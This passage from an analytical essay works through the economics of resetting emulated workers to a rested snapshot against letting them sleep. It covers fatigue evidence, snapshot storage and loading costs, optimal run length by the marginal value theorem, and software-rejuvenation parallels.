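For routine work, *q* is probably between 1 and 1.25 compared with a maintained worker who sleeps properly. The low end fits the reviews of short breaks and the steady performance of rested people through the day, and the high end fits the aircraft task. Resetting would then multiply output by 2 to 2.5 for a worker on twelve-hour days, and by 3 to 3.75 for one on eight-hour days. Most of that gain comes from the extra working hours, so it would remain even if fatigue had no effect on work.

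Larger values of *q* can easily come from a model's assumptions. Darden's *Time to Get Some Rest* describes a model by Manel Baucells and Lin Zhao in which a person who grades exams for ten hours without a break finishes 15, while a person who takes three 45-minute breaks finishes 19 in seven and a half hours of work. That is nearly 70% more exams per working hour, but the gain follows from the model's assumptions about how fatigue builds up and slows people down.

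Shulman could fairly object that none of these human studies compares a person's best hour with her average one. He wanted copies of the worker in her best state, which may depend on mood, interest and a recent good idea as well as on sleep. On a hard drafting problem, the gap between best and average could be far larger than any difference found in reaction-time tests. But part of a best hour is luck. If the firm picks whichever of forty snapshots wrote the best draft of one contract, that snapshot will usually do less well on the next, so the firm would have to test each snapshot on many contracts to find out how much of the advantage lasts.

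### What sleep does for memory

Sleep also helps people keep what they have learned. On the usual account, the sleeping brain replays some of the day's experience and strengthens the connections that store it. A lawyer whom the firm will erase at six doesn't need this, since what she learned on Monday will be erased with her. Sleep would only restore her alertness, and loading the snapshot does that more cheaply.

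A worker still needs sleep if the firm intends to keep her memories, as with a trainee building up years of skill or the lawyer from whom each day's spurs branch off. When many copies share the training, the cost of this sleep per copy is small. If a third of a twenty-year training is spent asleep, each of 100,000 copies has to earn back the cost of about 35 minutes of hardware time. The benefit is less clear for a lawyer who reads a client's file before forty copies draft from it. A night's sleep before the snapshot might help her remember the file, but copies who run for only an hour would probably remember it well enough without that.

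Waking rest can also help with thinking. Wendsche and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses in which breaks improved learning and problem-solving. A lawyer stuck on a clause may see the answer when she returns to it after lunch, remembering what she tried that morning. A new copy from the morning's snapshot hasn't made those attempts and may well get stuck in the same place. For a problem like this, the firm might do better to give the tired copy a lunch break than to replace her.

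## What do copying and storing a worker cost beside running one?

Resetting a worker saves the owner a night's worth of hardware time, but she has to store the snapshot all year and load it into the machines for each new copy. Whether storing and loading it is cheap depends on how much data a snapshot holds and how much computing an emulation needs. Both depend on how much of the brain's detail an emulation has to include, which nobody knows yet.

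### How big a snapshot would be

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the storage and computing needed for brain models ranging from crude to molecular. They calculated storage by multiplying the number of parts in each model by the bytes needed to describe each part. In a model of spiking neurons, where each neuron is a simple unit that fires when its input gets high enough, almost all the data describes connections. They assumed 10¹⁵ connections (a million billion) and eight bytes for each connection, four to identify the neurons it joins and four to record its current state. That comes to 8 petabytes, or 8,000 terabytes.

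Newer estimates at a similar level of detail are somewhat lower. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) gives about 1 petabyte for the strengths of 10¹⁵ synapses, not counting the wiring. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo whose writer did many of the calculations with an AI model, gives 3 to 5 petabytes for the whole state of a brain with 170 trillion synapses. Feng and colleagues' human-scale simulator needs at least 4,608 computing nodes, with about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, to hold its model.

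All these estimates assume that a few bytes are enough to describe a synapse, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Zanichelli and colleagues' two scenarios leave out long-term changes in synapses, so their emulations could not form new memories. The memo's figure includes some data for learning, but if learning depends on the chemistry inside each synapse, a snapshot might have to record that too. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure rises to 1,000 petabytes for a model that tracks a hundred metabolites throughout the brain.

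The computing estimates are even further apart. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Joe Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a mind that matches the human brain's abilities in a brain-like way but need not be a copy of any particular person. The memo's estimate for emulating a particular brain at human speed is between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Giving the emulation a convincing virtual world would add little, since Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this would take several hundred trillion calculations a second, less than a hundredth of the low end of that range.

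### A year's storage, one loading and an hour's work

A worked example needs a definite size, some prices and a few assumptions about the machines. Suppose that:

- The lawyer's snapshot is 4 petabytes, the middle of the memo's range.
- Her whole state has to sit in the fast memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. Each holds 80 gigabytes, so one instance needs 50,000 of them.
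- She runs at human speed. The 50,000 GPUs could do about 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, which is more than she needs, so memory decides how many the owner rents.
- A GPU rents for $2 an hour and storage for $20 per terabyte per month. Both are the memo's round figures, not quotations from a supplier.
- The snapshot is in the same building as the GPUs, and the storage system can deliver 10 terabytes a second. The owner pays for the GPUs while they wait but pays no separate charge for moving the data.

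| | Where the cost comes from | Cost | The same money would run her for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the snapshot for a year | 4,000 terabytes at $20 a month | $960,000 | 9.6 hours |
| Load it once | 50,000 GPUs waiting 400 seconds | $11,000 | 6.7 minutes |
| Run one instance for an hour | 50,000 GPUs at $2 | $100,000 | 1 hour |

If the firm resets the lawyer on 250 working days a year, each reset costs about $3,800 in storage and $11,000 in loading. Running her through eight hours of sleep would cost $800,000, more than fifty times as much. Briefing the new copy would cost extra, but even with an hour of briefing, a reset would be far cheaper than running her overnight.

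Running costs would have to fall five-hundredfold, from $100,000 an hour, to match the memo's figure of about $200 for a senior knowledge worker. The memo's own estimate for an emulation is lower, at $40,000 an hour on 20,000 GPUs, but those would hold only 1.6 petabytes. Engineers would have to shrink the worker's state by more than half to fit, perhaps by removing weak synapses. The ratios in the table may stay accurate longer than the prices because computing and memory have become cheaper at roughly similar rates (Grace 2015, *Time flies when robots rule the earth*).

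The size of the snapshot hardly affects how storage costs compare with running costs. A lawyer twice as large would need twice the storage and twice as many GPUs, so a year's storage would still cost as much as 9.6 hours of running. Buying disks would be cheaper than renting space. The memo's estimate for disks works out to $10 to $50 per terabyte, or $40,000 to $200,000 for the lawyer, before electricity and staff.

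The cost of loading is harder to estimate. If the storage delivered only 1 terabyte a second, the GPUs would wait 67 minutes, and starting a copy for an hour's work would cost more than the work. If the snapshot had to come from another provider that charged $50 a terabyte, the transfer would add $200,000. But each node of the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used could fill its fast memory over the network in about a third of a second, if something could supply the data at that rate. Each node also has eight times as much ordinary memory as fast memory, so an owner might keep a rested copy there, beside the processors. Loading would then take seconds, and briefing would probably make up most of the restart cost, which partly determines how short a run can be.

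### Why the level of detail matters most

The level of detail has by far the largest effect of any assumption. The next table applies the same prices to Sandberg and Bostrom's figures and, like the memo, assumes each GPU performs 67 trillion calculations a second. For each level, the owner rents enough GPUs to meet both the memory and computing requirements.

| What the model keeps track of | Snapshot | Calculations per second | Running for one hour | A year's storage equals |
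|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 terabytes | 10¹⁵ | $1,250 | 9.6 hours of running |
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ | $200,000 | 9.6 hours |
| Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10 petabytes | 10²² | $300 million | 29 seconds |
| Metabolites in each part | 1,000 petabytes | 10²⁵ | $300 billion | 3 seconds |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 1 million petabytes | 10³⁰ | $30 quadrillion | 0.03 seconds |

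Moving from a spiking-neuron model to the detailed electrical model makes the snapshot a quarter larger but requires ten thousand times as much computing. Running one emulation of the detailed kind would take about 150 million GPUs. The memo's forecast for the end of 2026 is the equivalent of 40 million worldwide. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a million dollars might buy enough memory for the detailed model by 2019, but enough computing power only between 2033 and 2068.

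Storage is a significant cost only if simple models are good enough. If brains need more detail than the worked example assumes, running an emulation becomes vastly more expensive, and storing one becomes cheap by comparison. That would strengthen the case for resets, provided anyone could afford to run the worker at all.

### Paused and retired workers

Pausing the lawyer saves money only if the owner also frees her GPUs. If her state stays in fast memory so that she can resume at once, she costs $100,000 an hour while idle. Saving her to disk avoids this cost, but she then has to be loaded again before she can resume. For gaps of less than about ten minutes, it would be cheaper to leave her in memory.

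Storage also limits how cheap retirement can get. As Grace explains Hanson's reasoning, an emulation at half speed needs half the computing but just as much memory, so below some speed memory becomes the main cost and slowing down further saves little. Hanson's middle estimate for that speed was a ten-billionth of human speed, within a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. The speed is much higher in the worked example, where the lawyer's disk storage costs about $110 an hour and her computing at a thousandth of human speed would cost about $100. Slowing her further would save at most half her cost. The two results differ so much because they depend on uncertain figures for the brain's memory and computing, and on whether a slow mind can keep its state on disk and process a little at a time.

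### An archive copy every five minutes

Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. An owner might want copies that often to recover from a crash, check what a worker knew at a certain moment, or find the state in which she worked best.

At the prices above, each complete copy adds about 0.11% to the cost of running the lawyer for as long as the owner keeps it. Keeping the latest 91 copies, which cover seven and a half hours, would add 10%. Keeping every copy for a year would cost 115 times as much as running her, because a year of continuous running produces about 105,000 copies.

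The claim is easier to believe for fast emulations. Hanson expects emulations to typically run at a thousand times human speed. If running costs rise in proportion, the lawyer at that speed costs a thousand times as much per clock hour, while a stored copy still costs $110. The owner could then keep about 91,000 copies, or ten subjective months of her life, for the same extra 10%.

Writing the copies would be a bigger problem than storing them. Saving a complete copy every five minutes of the worker's subjective time would require writing 13 terabytes a second at human speed and 13,000 at a thousand times human speed. To save that often, the owner would almost certainly have to record only what had changed since the last save.

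### Sharing a snapshot and storing only the changes

Loading a snapshot doesn't alter it, so any number of instances can start from the same stored file. If an employer starts a million copies a day from one template, the year's storage comes to about a quarter of a cent per copy. The owner would want a second file in another building in case of fire, but a larger workforce wouldn't require more stored files.

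Each running instance needs its own memory for whatever changes as it works. But much of its state would still match that of other copies, and copies on the same machines might be able to share one set of the unchanged data. The 50,000 GPUs in the worked example have enough computing power to run between three and eleven lawyers and lack only the memory. Sharing could therefore cut the cost of an hour's work severalfold. It would work best for fresh copies of one snapshot, which have had little time to diverge. Nobody has built such a system, and moving data between chips might become the limit instead.

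The same overlap lets further snapshots take up less storage. An owner can store Monday's state in full and, for Tuesday, only the differences. According to the memo, the brain's wiring changes over days to weeks, and in Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking model the wiring takes up half the data. A copy made five minutes after the last one could therefore leave out nearly all of the wiring data.

The saving could be much greater if few synapses change noticeably in five minutes. If 1% do, and each change takes eight bytes to record (six to identify the synapse and two for its new value), the list of changes would be about 14 terabytes, a third of one percent of a full snapshot. Writing it would take a second and a half. Keeping every list for a year would add about 40% to running costs, whereas keeping every full snapshot would multiply them by more than a hundred. The owner could cut storage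 further by keeping only one old copy per day.

The 1% is only an assumption. If an emulation reproduces the noise of real neurons in every synapse, most of the numbers may change slightly from one moment to the next. The owner would then have to decide which differences to ignore, at some risk to the worker. Storing snapshots as a chain of differences is also fragile, because damage to the original file ruins every later snapshot that depends on it.

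An owner with plenty of computing power could store even less. Because the program applies a fixed rule at each step, the owner could recreate the lawyer's state at three in the afternoon from the morning's snapshot and an exact record of every input she received after it, including any random numbers. But this would mean running her through those hours again, which would take as much computing as the first time.

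### How a snapshot goes out of date

Good backups can preserve a snapshot indefinitely, but its knowledge will go out of date. A contract lawyer saved in January knows none of the court rulings since. If each month adds ten minutes of essential reading, after three years every new copy has to read for six hours before starting work, which leaves four hours of a ten-hour day. The firm can have one copy do the reading and save her as the new snapshot, as it would after having a copy read a client's file. But she still hasn't argued a case under the new rulings, and she doesn't know the clients who have dealt with her copies for three years.

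A snapshot also preserves its owner's mistakes in choosing or training the worker. If the lawyer misreads a certain kind of liability clause, every copy misreads it the same way. A thousand copies are therefore poor at checking one another, unlike a thousand human lawyers, who would make different mistakes and catch some of each other's. An opponent who finds the weakness can use it against every copy. Correcting one copy doesn't help the next, who starts without the correction. The firm can add a warning to every briefing, which works well for a known mistake about liability clauses but less well for a bad habit that the lawyer can't see in herself.

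The short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer qntm, is about a snapshot that stays in use for decades. It is written as an encyclopaedia article about the first brain scan that runs successfully, which researchers make in 2031 from a neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo. The file is nearly a million terabytes at first, but better compression later brings it below seven, so storage is no reason to stop using it. From the early 2060s, though, the scan's work on analysis and reports gets measurably worse than that of newer scans, mainly because it doesn't understand how technology, society and politics have changed. The article calls this "context drift". The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how fast a real snapshot would age. But the mechanism doesn't rely on unusual assumptions, since a person who slept for thirty years would have the same trouble.

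### Keeping templates current

Bostrom proposes a separate learning track, whose best workers become the new templates. These trainees run continuously, with proper rest, and may produce nothing for sale, so whether they are worth the expense depends on how many copies share it.

Suppose each year out of date reduces the output of a template's copies by 2%, and that one trainee running all year, 8,760 hours of hardware time, prevents the loss. A copy who works ten hours a day puts in 3,650 hours a year, and 2% of that is 73 hours. The hours saved match the trainee's hours once about 120 copies share the template. With a million copies, the employer could run more than eight thousand trainees and still use fewer hours than they save. In a specialist trade with work for only thirty copies, it would be cheaper to let the template age for several years and then retrain it, or to employ one lawyer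 who keeps working and learning.

A trainee can catch up only if she runs fast enough to learn faster than the world changes. The memo estimates that early emulations could reach about five times human speed, so a year of training would take ten weeks. At a thousand times human speed it would take less than nine hours. But Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, and thinks that workers slower than a thousand times human speed would see their jobs change before their careers ended. In that economy a template might be badly out of date within a month.

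Running the trainee continuously also ages her. Hanson expects emulations to be most productive at a subjective age of fifty or more, but to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective century passes in about five weeks. An employer might therefore be better off pausing the trainee whenever she has nothing new to learn, and returning to a younger snapshot once she becomes too inflexible.

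Updating a template may also remove something the employer valued. In "Lena", most later scans wake in terror because they know what employers do with scans like them. Acevedo's scan wakes cheerful because researchers made it before that industry existed, and its operators get the best cooperation by telling it that the year is 2033. Retraining it would teach it about the 2060s, including what had happened to its other copies.

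## How long should one instance run before it is reset?

Resetting the lawyer every few minutes would use most of the hardware time on loading and briefing new copies, but waiting two days would mean she does much of her work while barely able to stay awake. The best run length is in between, and it depends mainly on how quickly her work declines and how much hardware time a restart takes. Nobody has measured either for an emulation, so all the figures in the worked examples are illustrative.

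### When a fresh copy becomes the better use of the hardware

Let *p*(*t*) be the lawyer's output per hour after she has worked for *t* hours, on a scale where a fresh copy produces 1 per hour. Let *s* be the restart cost in hours of hardware time, and *T* the run length. One cycle of restarting and working uses *s* + *T* hours of hardware, so her output per hour of hardware time is

*A*(*T*) = (total output from 0 to *T*) / (*s* + *T*)

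The owner wants *A* to be as large as possible. Consider whether to let her work one more minute. During that minute she produces at the rate *p*(*T*), while the same hardware spent on whole cycles produces *A*(*T*) on average. If *p*(*T*) is higher, the extra minute pulls the average up, just as a good mark raises a student's average. If it is lower, the extra minute pulls the average down. The owner should therefore reset her when her current output has fallen to the average:

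*p*(*T*) = *A*(*T*)

Calculus gives the same result, because the slope of *A* is (*p*(*T*) − *A*(*T*)) / (*s* + *T*), which is zero when *p*(*T*) = *A*(*T*). Under this rule the owner ends the lawyer's run while she is still doing useful work, once her productivity falls below what a new copy would average with the restart time included.

The simplest decline is a straight line, *p*(*t*) = 1 − *at*, where *a* is the output she loses with each hour. Her total output by time *T* is then *T* − *aT*²/2. Putting this into the rule and solving for *T* gives

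*T* = −*s* + √(*s*² + 2*s*/*a*)

If her rate of work falls by five percentage points an hour (*a* = 0.05) and a restart takes half an hour (*s* = 0.5), the best run is 4 hours. She does 3.6 hours' worth of fresh work and uses 4.5 hours of hardware, including the restart. That is an average of 0.80 per hour of hardware, which is also her rate of work at the end of the fourth hour.

When restarts take little time, the best run length grows roughly with the square root of the time lost to each restart, so quadrupling that time makes the best run about twice as long. The best run is 1.9 hours at *s* = 0.1 (six minutes) and 7.2 hours at *s* = 2 (two hours).

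Small errors in timing lower the average only slightly. With the half-hour restart, a three-hour run averages 0.79, a six-hour run 0.78, and an eight-hour run still averages 0.75. Very short runs do worse, with a one-hour run averaging 0.65.

That counts against Shulman's proposal to delete each copy as soon as it finishes a short task. If the task takes an hour and a restart takes half an hour, the owner gets 19% less from the hardware than with four-hour runs, and would do better to give the same copy the next task. If a restart takes six minutes, the loss is only 2%. One-hour runs would be the best choice only if a restart took less than two minutes or the lawyer tired much faster. Loading alone took 6.7 minutes of hardware time in the earlier example with 50,000 GPUs. With a restart of that length, her output would have to drop by 18% in the first hour for one-hour runs to be best. Hanson's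 hour-long spurs may still make sense for other reasons, such as protecting private information.

### Against a worker who goes home and sleeps

Suppose a maintained lawyer also declines by five points an hour, and a night's sleep fully restores her. On an eight-hour day, she does 6.4 hours' worth of fresh work and uses 24 hours of hardware, or 0.27 per hardware hour. On a twelve-hour day, she does 8.4 hours' worth, or 0.35. The reset lawyer, at 0.80, is about 3.0 times as productive as a maintained lawyer working eight-hour days and 2.3 times as productive as one working twelve-hour days. As with Hanson's similar estimate for spurs, most of the difference comes from the hours when a maintained worker isn't working.

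A night off can be treated as a very long restart. The lawyer on twelve-hour days uses twelve hours of hardware time to return to her rested state, while a reset uses half an hour. Resetting therefore loses its advantage over her when a restart takes about twelve hours.

| Restart cost | Best run | Output per hardware hour | Compared with an 8-hour maintained day | Compared with a 12-hour maintained day |
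|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1.9 hours | 0.90 | 3.4 times | 2.6 times |
| 30 minutes | 4.0 hours | 0.80 | 3.0 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 hours | 7.2 hours | 0.64 | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 hours | 10.6 hours | 0.47 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 hours | 13.0 hours | 0.35 | 1.3 times | equal |
| 20 hours | 14.6 hours | 0.27 | equal | 0.8 times |

If the maintained lawyer's owner also cut out her evenings and had her work all sixteen waking hours, the lawyer would produce 0.40 per hardware hour, and the break-even point for a restart would be nine hours.

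A decline of five points an hour is probably too steep for a lawyer who sleeps properly. It leaves her at 60% of her best after eight hours, whereas well-rested people in one experiment performed almost steadily for sixteen hours. A decline of one point an hour hardly changes the comparison. Resetting is still 2.8 times as productive as the eight-hour day and 1.9 times as productive as the twelve-hour day, but the best run length rises from 4 hours to 9.5. If her output didn't fall at all for sixteen hours and then fell by five points an hour, the best run length would be about 16.6 hours.

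The shape of the decline therefore affects how often to reset the lawyer much more than whether resetting is worthwhile. If concentration fades within an hour or two, the owner would want short runs like Shulman's. If people stay sharp until bedtime, Bostrom's single reset at the end of the day would waste less on restarts. The human evidence suggests that the answer depends on the job, with short runs suiting work like watching a screen for rare events and longer ones suiting ordinary office work.

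### Briefing one copy for many runs

The twelve-hour break-even assumes that restarting doesn't tire the new copy. Loading doesn't tire her because she isn't running yet, but briefing does because she has to do the reading. If the whole restart is spent reading, and reading tires her as fast as drafting does, resetting becomes worse than the twelve-hour day once the briefing takes about 4.8 hours, and worse than the eight-hour day at about 6.4 hours.

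The client's file in the earlier example takes six hours to read. If loading takes 0.1 hours and every copy has to read the file herself, each copy starts drafting at 70% of her best and averages only 0.28 per hardware hour, even with the best run length. A maintained lawyer working twelve-hour days would easily outperform her, because she reads the file once and remembers it.

Shulman's procedure for longer jobs avoids this by having one copy do the reading for all the others. If that copy also sleeps before the firm saves her, the briefing takes sixteen hours, or 0.4 hours for each of forty runs. Loading adds 0.1 hours, which brings the restart overhead to half an hour per run. Output is then 0.80 per hardware hour, nearly three times what the firm got when every copy read the file.

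Skipping the night's sleep would cut the time lost to each restart to 15 minutes, but the tired copies could average at most 0.58.

Whether to reset a worker therefore depends on how many runs can share one briefing. It takes at least two runs from the rested, briefed snapshot to beat the twelve-hour day, since two would average 0.42 and one would average only 0.30. Faster loading can't help much when each new copy needs hours of preparation that no other copy will use.

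### Putting a price on what she forgets

The maintained lawyer remembers her past work, which should make her better at the job, but the comparison so far hasn't counted this. In the example with a half-hour restart, maintaining her would become the better choice only if her learning made her 2.3 times as productive as a fresh copy when she works twelve-hour days, or 3 times as productive when she works eight-hour days.

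Ordinary experience would take years to produce a gain that large. If each year of practice made her 10% more productive, she would need almost nine years to reach 2.3 times her starting level and eleven and a half to reach 3 times. Her lead over the template would grow that much only if the template stayed the same. In practice the firm would keep updating it, so the maintained worker should be compared with a copy of the latest template.

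The case for maintenance is strongest when a worker needs experience that changes daily and that only one instance can use. Bostrom's author is the clearest example. A 100,000-word manuscript takes about seven hours to read at 240 words a minute. If a new copy of the author had to read all of it before writing, and the reading tired her, she would average 0.24 per hardware hour, which is worse than either maintained schedule. Saving her each evening would preserve her memory of the day's chapter but also her tiredness, and letting her sleep first would be maintenance.

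The contract lawyer is a milder case. Suppose each reset costs her half an hour of relearning where the negotiation stands, on top of the half-hour restart. Her best run lengthens to about 5.4 hours and her average falls to 0.73, still twice what she would produce on twelve-hour days. With good notes she would lose little time to forgetting, and she could write them before each reset, as some software agents already do. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers reset an AI agent's session every hour and told it five minutes beforehand to update its memory files. If the agent spent all five minutes writing notes, the handover took about 8% of its time.

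### Foraging birds and worn machines

Ecologists worked out the same rule for animals that feed on scattered patches of food. A bird finds food more and more slowly as it empties a bush, but it can't eat while flying to the next one. In 1976 Eric Charnov showed that the bird should leave when its feeding rate drops to the best average rate it can achieve across the whole habitat, a result called the marginal value theorem. In the lawyer's case, a fresh copy corresponds to a fresh bush and restarting corresponds to the flight.

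The theorem predicts that animals will stay longer in each patch when the patches are farther apart, just as the owner should run the lawyer for longer when restarts are expensive. Great tits behaved as predicted in a 1977 experiment by R. A. Cowie. *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory* (Green, 1989) reports that many other studies broadly agree with the theory. These results show that the arithmetic suits a wide range of problems with diminishing returns, but they don't show how fast an emulation would tire.

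Engineers studied a closely related problem in machines that break down more often as they wear. Barlow and Hunter (1960), in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, looked for the service schedule that keeps a machine running the largest fraction of the time in the long run, and showed that with suitable costs the same solution also gives the lowest cost. Under one of their two policies, age replacement, the operator replaces the machine when it fails or reaches a set age, whichever comes first. Under the other, the operator services the machine after a set number of running hours and makes only quick repairs in between, which restart it but leave it as worn as before.

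Both calculations assume that a service makes the machine as good as new. Its history then divides into cycles with the same odds each time, so the long-run fraction of time it spends running is the average running time per cycle divided by the average cycle length, which is the form *A*(*T*) takes. The assumption fits an emulation better than a machine, because copies loaded from the same snapshot start out identical, while a serviced engine is never quite new.

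The policy with quick repairs is the closer match to a tiring lawyer, because somebody can fix her lapses during the day without making her less tired. Suppose a machine needs half an hour (*s*) for a full service, and the repair time needed per running hour grows by 0.05 hours (*a*) with each running hour since the last service. The best interval between services is √(2*s*/*a*), or about 4.5 running hours, compared with 4 hours for the lawyer. The intervals differ slightly because the machine stops for repairs, whereas the lawyer keeps working at a reduced rate.

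Planned replacement is worthwhile only if the failure rate rises with age. Otherwise, as ReliaWiki's *Preventive Maintenance* points out, it may cost more than it saves. Similarly, resetting the lawyer for fatigue is worthwhile only if her output declines during a run. If it didn't, the formula's best run would be endless.

### When the lawyer has a bad hour

The rule works well when output declines steadily, but people have temporary dips. Suppose the lawyer works at full rate for three hours, drops to 0.6 for an hour after lunch, recovers fully for the next four hours and is then exhausted. If a restart takes half an hour, her average at the end of the third hour is 0.86, so an owner applying the rule would reset her when she dips to 0.6. Waiting until the end of the eighth hour would give a higher average of 0.89. If a restart takes six minutes, resetting before the dip is better, with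 an average of 0.97 compared with 0.94 for waiting.

Green describes a more general rule, by the mathematician John McNamara, that handles such cases. A forager should stay as long as some plan for the rest of its visit would gain more than it would gain in the same time at its best long-run average rate. The owner would have to look ahead in the same way, and so would need to know that the lawyer usually recovers by three o'clock. That might be fairly easy to learn from thousands of earlier copies of the same snapshot.

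Copies can also vary in ways the owner can't predict. For example, one may have a pleasant client while another is shouted at all morning. Green shows how much responding to such differences can matter. In his example, a predator that used its catches so far to judge each patch found 8.07 prey per unit of time, while one that ignored this evidence found 4.60, or 43% less. Using the same rule for when to leave large and small patches reduced the rate by only 1%.

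That example has very uneven patches, so an early run of catches suggests more will follow. Green reports that when past catches carry no information about what is left, leaving after a fixed time is the best of three simple rules. The same distinction suggests that an employer could reset workers after a fixed time if they are copies from one snapshot who serve similar customers. They start out identical and have similar days, so a fixed run length should lose little. Copies who negotiate different contracts would need somebody to watch their work to decide when to reset them.

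A sudden decline can be easier to handle than a gradual one. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idling loops. The researchers found that hourly resets helped, but they don't claim an hour is the best interval, and they expect to stop needing resets as agents get better at long tasks.

### When the job gets harder, not the worker more tired

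A worker's output can drop because the work has become harder, even if she isn't tired. The last third of a contract may be harder than the first, since every new clause has to agree with all the earlier ones. A fresh copy would face the same clauses and know less about how they got there. The owner has to subtract the decline caused by harder work before using the formula, or will reset her too soon.

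*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how often AI agents succeeded at tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling in the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the agents kept their full history, and by half when the history was compressed. Padding the history with extra text did not make the decline significantly steeper, so the length of the record wasn't the main problem. These agents don't tire as people do, but the result is a reason not to assume that a worker who does worse late in a job would do better with less memory of it.

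An employer of emulations could separate the two causes by experiment. When a contract is two-thirds finished, the firm could have both the tired copy who has worked on it all day and a fresh copy with notes finish it separately, then compare the results. Repeating this with many contracts would show how much of the decline a reset removes.

### Work that cannot stop on schedule

The formula also assumes that the owner can stop the lawyer at any moment. If her four hours run out during a hearing, the owner would probably let her finish, because a replacement would have to learn what a witness had just said and how he had said it.

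Delaying a reset until a task is finished usually loses little output, because output per hardware hour changes slowly around the best run length. With a half-hour restart, keeping the worker running through an unbroken seven-hour hearing lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.77. A twelve-hour negotiation would lower it to 0.67, still almost twice what she would average on a maintained twelve-hour day. The owner has to let her sleep only when the work needs one continuous memory for several days.

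Cutting her off regardless could do much more harm. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the problem in AI agents whose history a program summarises at fixed intervals to save space. In one case, the summary came in the middle of the agent's reasoning and removed four facts the agent had already verified, so it had to guess. But if the program waits until the history is nearly full, old and mistaken material will have been affecting the agent's work for many steps. A sensible employer would set an approximate run length and reset the lawyer at the next natural break, such as the end of a clause or a call.

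### Mistakes that come to light later

The calculation counts a clause as finished the moment the lawyer writes it. If the clause has a mistake that nobody notices for three weeks, the calculation counted too much work as done, and the copy who wrote the clause is gone. Her successor has to work out what she was trying to do before correcting it. If the firm has an archive copy from just before the mistake, it could start that copy and ask her, but this would require another restart and storing the copy until then.

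The best run is shorter if mistakes become more likely as she tires. Suppose the chance of a serious mistake in any hour rises by one in a thousand for each hour she has already worked, and each mistake takes twenty hours of fresh work to fix. These mistakes lower the average as much as an extra two points of decline an hour would, and shorten the best run from 4 hours to 3.3.

When a mistake surfaces weeks later, the instance that made it is no longer there to fix it. Changing the run length by an hour or two doesn't help, so this is a drawback of resetting at all. In the main example, the extra work of fixing such mistakes would have to use up 56% of the reset lawyer's output before the maintained lawyer on twelve-hour days caught up. That seems unlikely for contracts, but less so for a bridge design or a large computer program, where later work depends on earlier work and one wrong number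 can spoil months of it.

Mistakes also spread when a new copy builds on what the last one left. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) tested five AI models on 68 long data-analysis tasks in which later questions depended on earlier answers. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last. The most common type of error specific to long tasks was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. The models also took fewer steps per question as the tasks went on, which probably meant they checked less.

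The researchers then tried a partial reset. At one point in each task, they cleared the agent's stored variables and intermediate results but kept the record of the conversation, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose slightly where the agent had been doing badly and fell substantially where it had been doing well. Some of this pattern may be chance, because Xu and colleagues sorted the tasks by the same scores they used for the comparison, and a run that happened to go badly will tend to look better on a second attempt. But they suggest a plausible explanation, which is that a restart clears out mistakes along with good work, so it helps most when the work is already going wrong. The same would apply to a lawyer's notes.

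An owner who resets the lawyer but passes on all her notes may therefore pass on her mistakes too. Passing on less would protect the next copy from some of them, but she would have to redo more of the work. For an important contract, the firm could occasionally start a copy from the client's file alone and compare her draft with the one the other copies have been building on.

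## What does computing practice show about restarting instead of repairing?

The run lengths calculated so far depend on guesses about how fast an emulated lawyer would tire. The evidence is better for ordinary software, because engineers often have to choose between restarting a failing program and repairing it, and some have measured the results.

A program that runs for weeks may get slower or crash more often even though nobody has changed its code. Engineers call this software ageing. A common cause is a memory leak, in which the program reserves memory for each request and never releases it. Each leak may be tiny, but a million requests may use up most of the memory. Rounding errors can build up in the same way.

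Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, described a method of preventing software failures that AT&T used in a system for collecting telephone billing data. The operator shuts the program down in an orderly way before it fails and immediately restarts it in a clean state. For a server, the operator does this when it is least busy. Huang and colleagues also worked out when preventing failures would justify the downtime.

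### A server with a memory leak

Andrzejak and Silva (2007), in *Deterministic Models of Software Aging and Optimal Rejuvenation Schedules*, tested Apache Axis 1.3, a program that handled web service requests and leaked memory badly. They sent it more requests than it could handle and recorded how many it completed each second. The rate started at about 300, rose above 400 as the program warmed up, and then declined. A restart took up to ten seconds. They used these measurements to calculate the average rate under different restart schedules.

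| Restart after | Requests per second just before the restart | Average, allowing for the restart |
|---|---|---|
| 60,200 requests (the best schedule) | 373 | 373 |
| 141,000 requests | 250 | 338 |
| 404,000 requests | 100 | 222 |
| 798,000 requests | 50 | 149 |

As with the lawyer's run length, the best schedule restarts the server when its current rate has fallen to its long-run average. At full load that happens about every two and a half minutes. Andrzejak and Silva averaged over requests rather than over time, which gives extra weight to periods when the server is fast. An average over time would make late restarts look even worse.

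Most programs age far more slowly. In *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server*, Grottke, Li and colleagues overloaded an Apache web server for 25 days, and its response time rose by 0.061 milliseconds an hour, or about 37 milliseconds in all. They also tested a setting that replaces each of the server's worker processes after a fixed number of requests. Replacing each process after 250 requests cut the server's capacity from 390 to 370 requests a second, while replacing it after 750 made no measurable difference.

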